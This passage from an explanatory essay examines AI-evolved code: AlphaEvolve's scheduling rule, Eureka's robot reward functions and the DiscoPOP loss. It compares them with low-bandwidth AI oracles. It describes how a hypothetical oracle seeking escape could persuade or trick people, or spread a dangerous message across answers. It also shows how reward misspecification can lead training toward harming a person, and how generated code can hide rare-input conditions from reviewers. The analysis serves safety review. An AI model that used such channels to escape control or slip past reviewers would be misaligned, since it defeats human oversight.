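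When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 0.7% figure that December in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues did not revise it but added newer uses of the system, including rules for removing data from caches and for merging files in Google's Spanner database. The file-merging rules reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. All these figures come from Google. Davis found the efficiency gains impressive but wrote that Google had not published enough information for him to evaluate them in depth.

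The gain accumulates over many decisions. Each one is only a choice among machines that could all run the job, but a 0.7% gain across a million machines would equal the capacity of 7,000 machines. A slightly worse rule could lose that much even if no single placement looked wrong.

The four inputs also limit what the function can do. It cannot send every urgent job to the most crowded machine, because urgency is not one of its inputs. It could treat urgent jobs differently only if they tended to request unusual amounts of CPU or memory.

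Google preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the choice. A network's behavior depends on many learned values, called weights, that people can't read the way they read a formula. According to Novikov and colleagues, the evolved code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

AlphaEvolve also produced a rule that runs during the training of Gemini, Google's language model. It chooses the block sizes a chip uses to divide up a large matrix multiplication. The researchers used half of their collected matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The rule made the operation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Apart from rounding, every block size gives the same product, so the rule speeds up training without changing what Gemini learns. An evolved function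 affects much more when the number it returns defines the training goal.

### Reward functions for robots

In reinforcement learning, a program called a *policy* chooses actions, and a *reward function* scores what happens at each step. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) made the reward function the evolved part.

GPT-4 received a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions. In each round it wrote 16 reward functions. A fixed algorithm used each one that worked to train a policy, and a separate, human-written measure scored how well the robot did the task. The next prompt contained the best reward function and a summary of how its components had changed during training. With five rounds in each of five independent searches, GPT-4 wrote up to 400 reward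 functions per task.

The 29 tasks covered ten kinds of simulated robot. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of them. In the detailed results, it matched or beat the experts on all 9 tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in another. Those 24 tasks are also 83% of the total, so the abstract's figure appears to include ties.

Some successful rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones, tending to be high where the expert's reward was low. The policies they produced still did much better on the task. An expert who judged these functions by how closely they resembled a familiar reward might have rejected them.

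In another experiment, people watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described what they wanted corrected, and GPT-4 revised the reward function. The new gait was slightly slower but safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the gait from Eureka's original best reward. The revised function changed the robot's movement only by returning different reward values, and it had no new access to the robot or the training program.

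Later systems keep this division of work. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward functions for robot navigation. Each is a Python function with a fixed name that takes the current state and returns one number, an interface as narrow as FunSearch's. The starting version combines a large bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and a penalty equal to the distance to the goal.

### Why training can amplify a score

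A sorting step can only reorder a list of permitted options. Training has no such list and produces new behavior by trying actions and strengthening whatever raises the total reward, including behavior that nobody considered when writing the function.

Suppose a navigation robot is 5 meters from its goal and a person is blocking the way. The reward at each step is the negative of the distance, or −5. If the person moves after 40 steps, the robot loses 200 points by waiting. A collision subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. If training simply adds up the rewards, and the bonus for reaching the goal is less than 100, it favors hitting the person. Each part of the reward looks reasonable alone, but the small penalties at each step add up to more than the collision penalty.

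A program that used the same number only to rank safe routes might choose a slow one, but it could not choose one that leads to a collision. That guarantee comes from the list of options. A reward function provides no such guarantee unless people separately restrict the robot's actions.

Training also applies one piece of generated code many times. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka-style systems make thousands of policy updates after each call to the language model, while its own method runs a single trial. It describes its method as cheaper and quicker to adapt, but weaker on tasks that benefit from extensive training. An error in a Eureka-style system's reward can affect all of those updates before anyone sees the finished behavior.

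Restricting the reward to components that people have written can prevent side effects in the reward code, but training can still produce unwanted behavior that scores well on those components. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with an earlier system, Language to Rewards, in which the model could only combine and adjust such components. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complicated ones.

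### DiscoPOP and the training of language models

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) evolved a *loss function*, whose value training is meant to reduce. Each training example was a prompt with two answers, one of which a human rater preferred. GPT-4 wrote loss functions that took the logarithms of the probabilities that the model being trained and a fixed reference model gave to the two answers, and returned one number.

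The researchers used each of about 100 functions to train a language model with about seven billion parameters, then had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to a set of conversation questions. On a separate test, the model trained with their preferred function, DiscoPOP, won 13.2% of comparisons against GPT-4, while the model trained with DPO, a standard human-designed loss, won 11.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the advantage is modest. The function with the highest grade during the search won only 10.7%.

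Both losses depend on a quantity ρ (rho), which measures how much further the model has moved toward the preferred answer than toward the rejected one since training began. It starts at 0. People choose a setting β (beta) that multiplies it. If *x* = βρ, the two functions are:

```
DPO      = ln(1 + exp(-x))
DiscoPOP = (1 - w) × ln(1 + exp(-x)) + w × exp(-x)
where w  = 1 / (1 + exp(-x / 0.05))
```

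DiscoPOP looks like a harmless blend, since both of its ingredients fall steadily as the model favors the preferred answer. But the weight *w* shifts quickly from the first ingredient to the larger second one, which creates a hump:

| *x* | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −0.12 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 (start) | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.07 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 0.30 | 0.554 | 0.740 |
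| 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

At the start of training, DiscoPOP's loss rises with a small move toward the preferred answer and falls with a small move toward the rejected one. Training has to get past this initial rise to learn the right preference. Lu and colleagues noted the loss's unusual shape and suggested that it might help, for instance by adding randomness to training.

The search used only β = 0.05. When the researchers trained a smaller model to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP worked with β between 0.025 and 1. With β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. Lu and colleagues think training settled in the dip to the left of the hump. The formula supports this explanation, because the top of the hump is at a ρ of about 1.4 when β is 0.05 but about 7 when β is 0.01, so the model has to move five times as far to cross it. With β at 2.5 or 5, the loss rose sharply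 and the model stopped producing valid numbers.

The loss function's source code was the same in all these runs, but changing one setting in the surrounding program made a working function train the opposite of the intended behavior.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches a family of loss functions with adjustable parameters instead of having a language model write code. It optimizes the loss on simulated robot tasks, then transfers it to language models. Such a family can rule out side effects, but the shape of the resulting loss still affects training in the same way as the shape of a loss written by a language model.

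### The comparison with low-bandwidth oracles

An older AI safety proposal, which is to use an *oracle*, also relies on limiting a system's output. An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, an extremely intelligent oracle whose goal is to escape its confinement. Even if the confinement is perfect, the oracle could write an answer that persuades or tricks people into releasing it.

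A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. Another option is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages. The oracle may still have escape as a goal, but no single answer available to it would let it escape.

Borg's list of suitable machines resembles the list of safe answers. In both cases, people decide what is acceptable before the system chooses, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the system's motives or intelligence. The comparison holds well for a single placement, because choosing among 1,000 machines conveys about 10 bits of information and every machine on the list can run the job.

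This limit holds less well over a long series of placements. A million placements at 10 bits each convey 10 million bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous together. In their example, people believe that any 5-bit message is safe but need a 10-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each. If nobody can check the first half before receiving the second, the oracles could together deliver a dangerous message.

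The danger of a secret message doesn't apply to a scheduling rule, because the rule has no goal of escaping. But placements that are harmless individually can still combine badly. For example, a rule could put every copy of a service on machines that share one power supply. Each machine would have enough room, but one power failure would stop the whole service. Borg would have to prevent this through its other objectives, because the evolved function has no information about power supplies.

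Armstrong and O'Rourke also require *episodic* rewards, so that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that together help it escape. The evaluator for a packing rule instead scores the whole sequence, so it favors placements that work well together. Good packing depends on this, but the original safety argument therefore can't apply unchanged.

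The language model's own output can also carry more information than a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, since a function of 300 characters has room for about 2,000 bits, while the oracle's answer comes from a list that people have vetted. A generated function is kept and may run millions of times on inputs that its reviewers had not seen when they approved it. It can include a condition that applies only to a rare kind of job and therefore never affects a test.

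The argument that a narrow output limits a function's effects is even weaker for rewards. A reward function that returns only 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit per call, but that can be enough to define a goal, and training could receive up to half a million bits over half a million steps. Having only two reward values also doesn't limit the robot to two actions. To make the result resemble a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, people would have to limit the trained robot's actions as well as the reward values.

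### Reviewing and withdrawing the function

People can respond to many of these concerns by reading the function before using it and withdrawing it if it causes trouble. The scheduling rule is short enough to analyze completely, so a reviewer can confirm that it is pure, see that it favors balanced machines, and work out its score for any job. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), an engineering director at the software company JetBrains says that engineers there still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

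Reviewers can still miss a rare input. As printed, the scheduling function divides by zero if a job requests no CPU or no memory. The function is pure, but it doesn't return a result for every input unless something else excludes those jobs. Borg may well exclude them, but a reviewer has to check that code too.

A misleading name can also hide an error. One reward that Ma and colleagues print, for a robot hand turning an object, subtracts an "angular velocity penalty". The name suggests that faster spinning costs more. The formula applies the penalty above a speed of 0.5, but then makes it shrink as the speed rises:

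| Speed of the spinning object | Amount subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 2.0 | 0.0001 |

The penalty is almost zero for an object that spins very fast, so it hardly discourages fast spinning. A reviewer who read only the variable names would approve it, but checking the code line by line with a few numbers would expose the problem.

Even someone who reads the formula correctly may not be able to predict the behavior it will produce. Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said that the rewards they designed were suboptimal. They could read and change their own code, but they still had trouble predicting how a system trained with it would behave. Review of a reward or loss function therefore has to include tests of the trained system under different settings.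 DiscoPOP's failure at β = 0.01 appeared only in such a test.

Withdrawing a function also works differently once it has been used for training. Google can restore the old scheduling rule and use it for the next job, although jobs already running may stay where they are. Deleting a reward function does not change a robot that has already learned from it. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out that systems like Eureka deliver the trained weights rather than the readable code. Someone would have to replace the policy with an earlier version or train a new one.

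Approval of a function can go out of date even if the code stays readable. Novikov and colleagues describe the scheduling rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. If those change, the rule could lose its advantage, as the evolved packing rule does on items of size 10. The code would look the same as when reviewers approved it, so Google can notice the loss only if it keeps measuring how much capacity is stranded.
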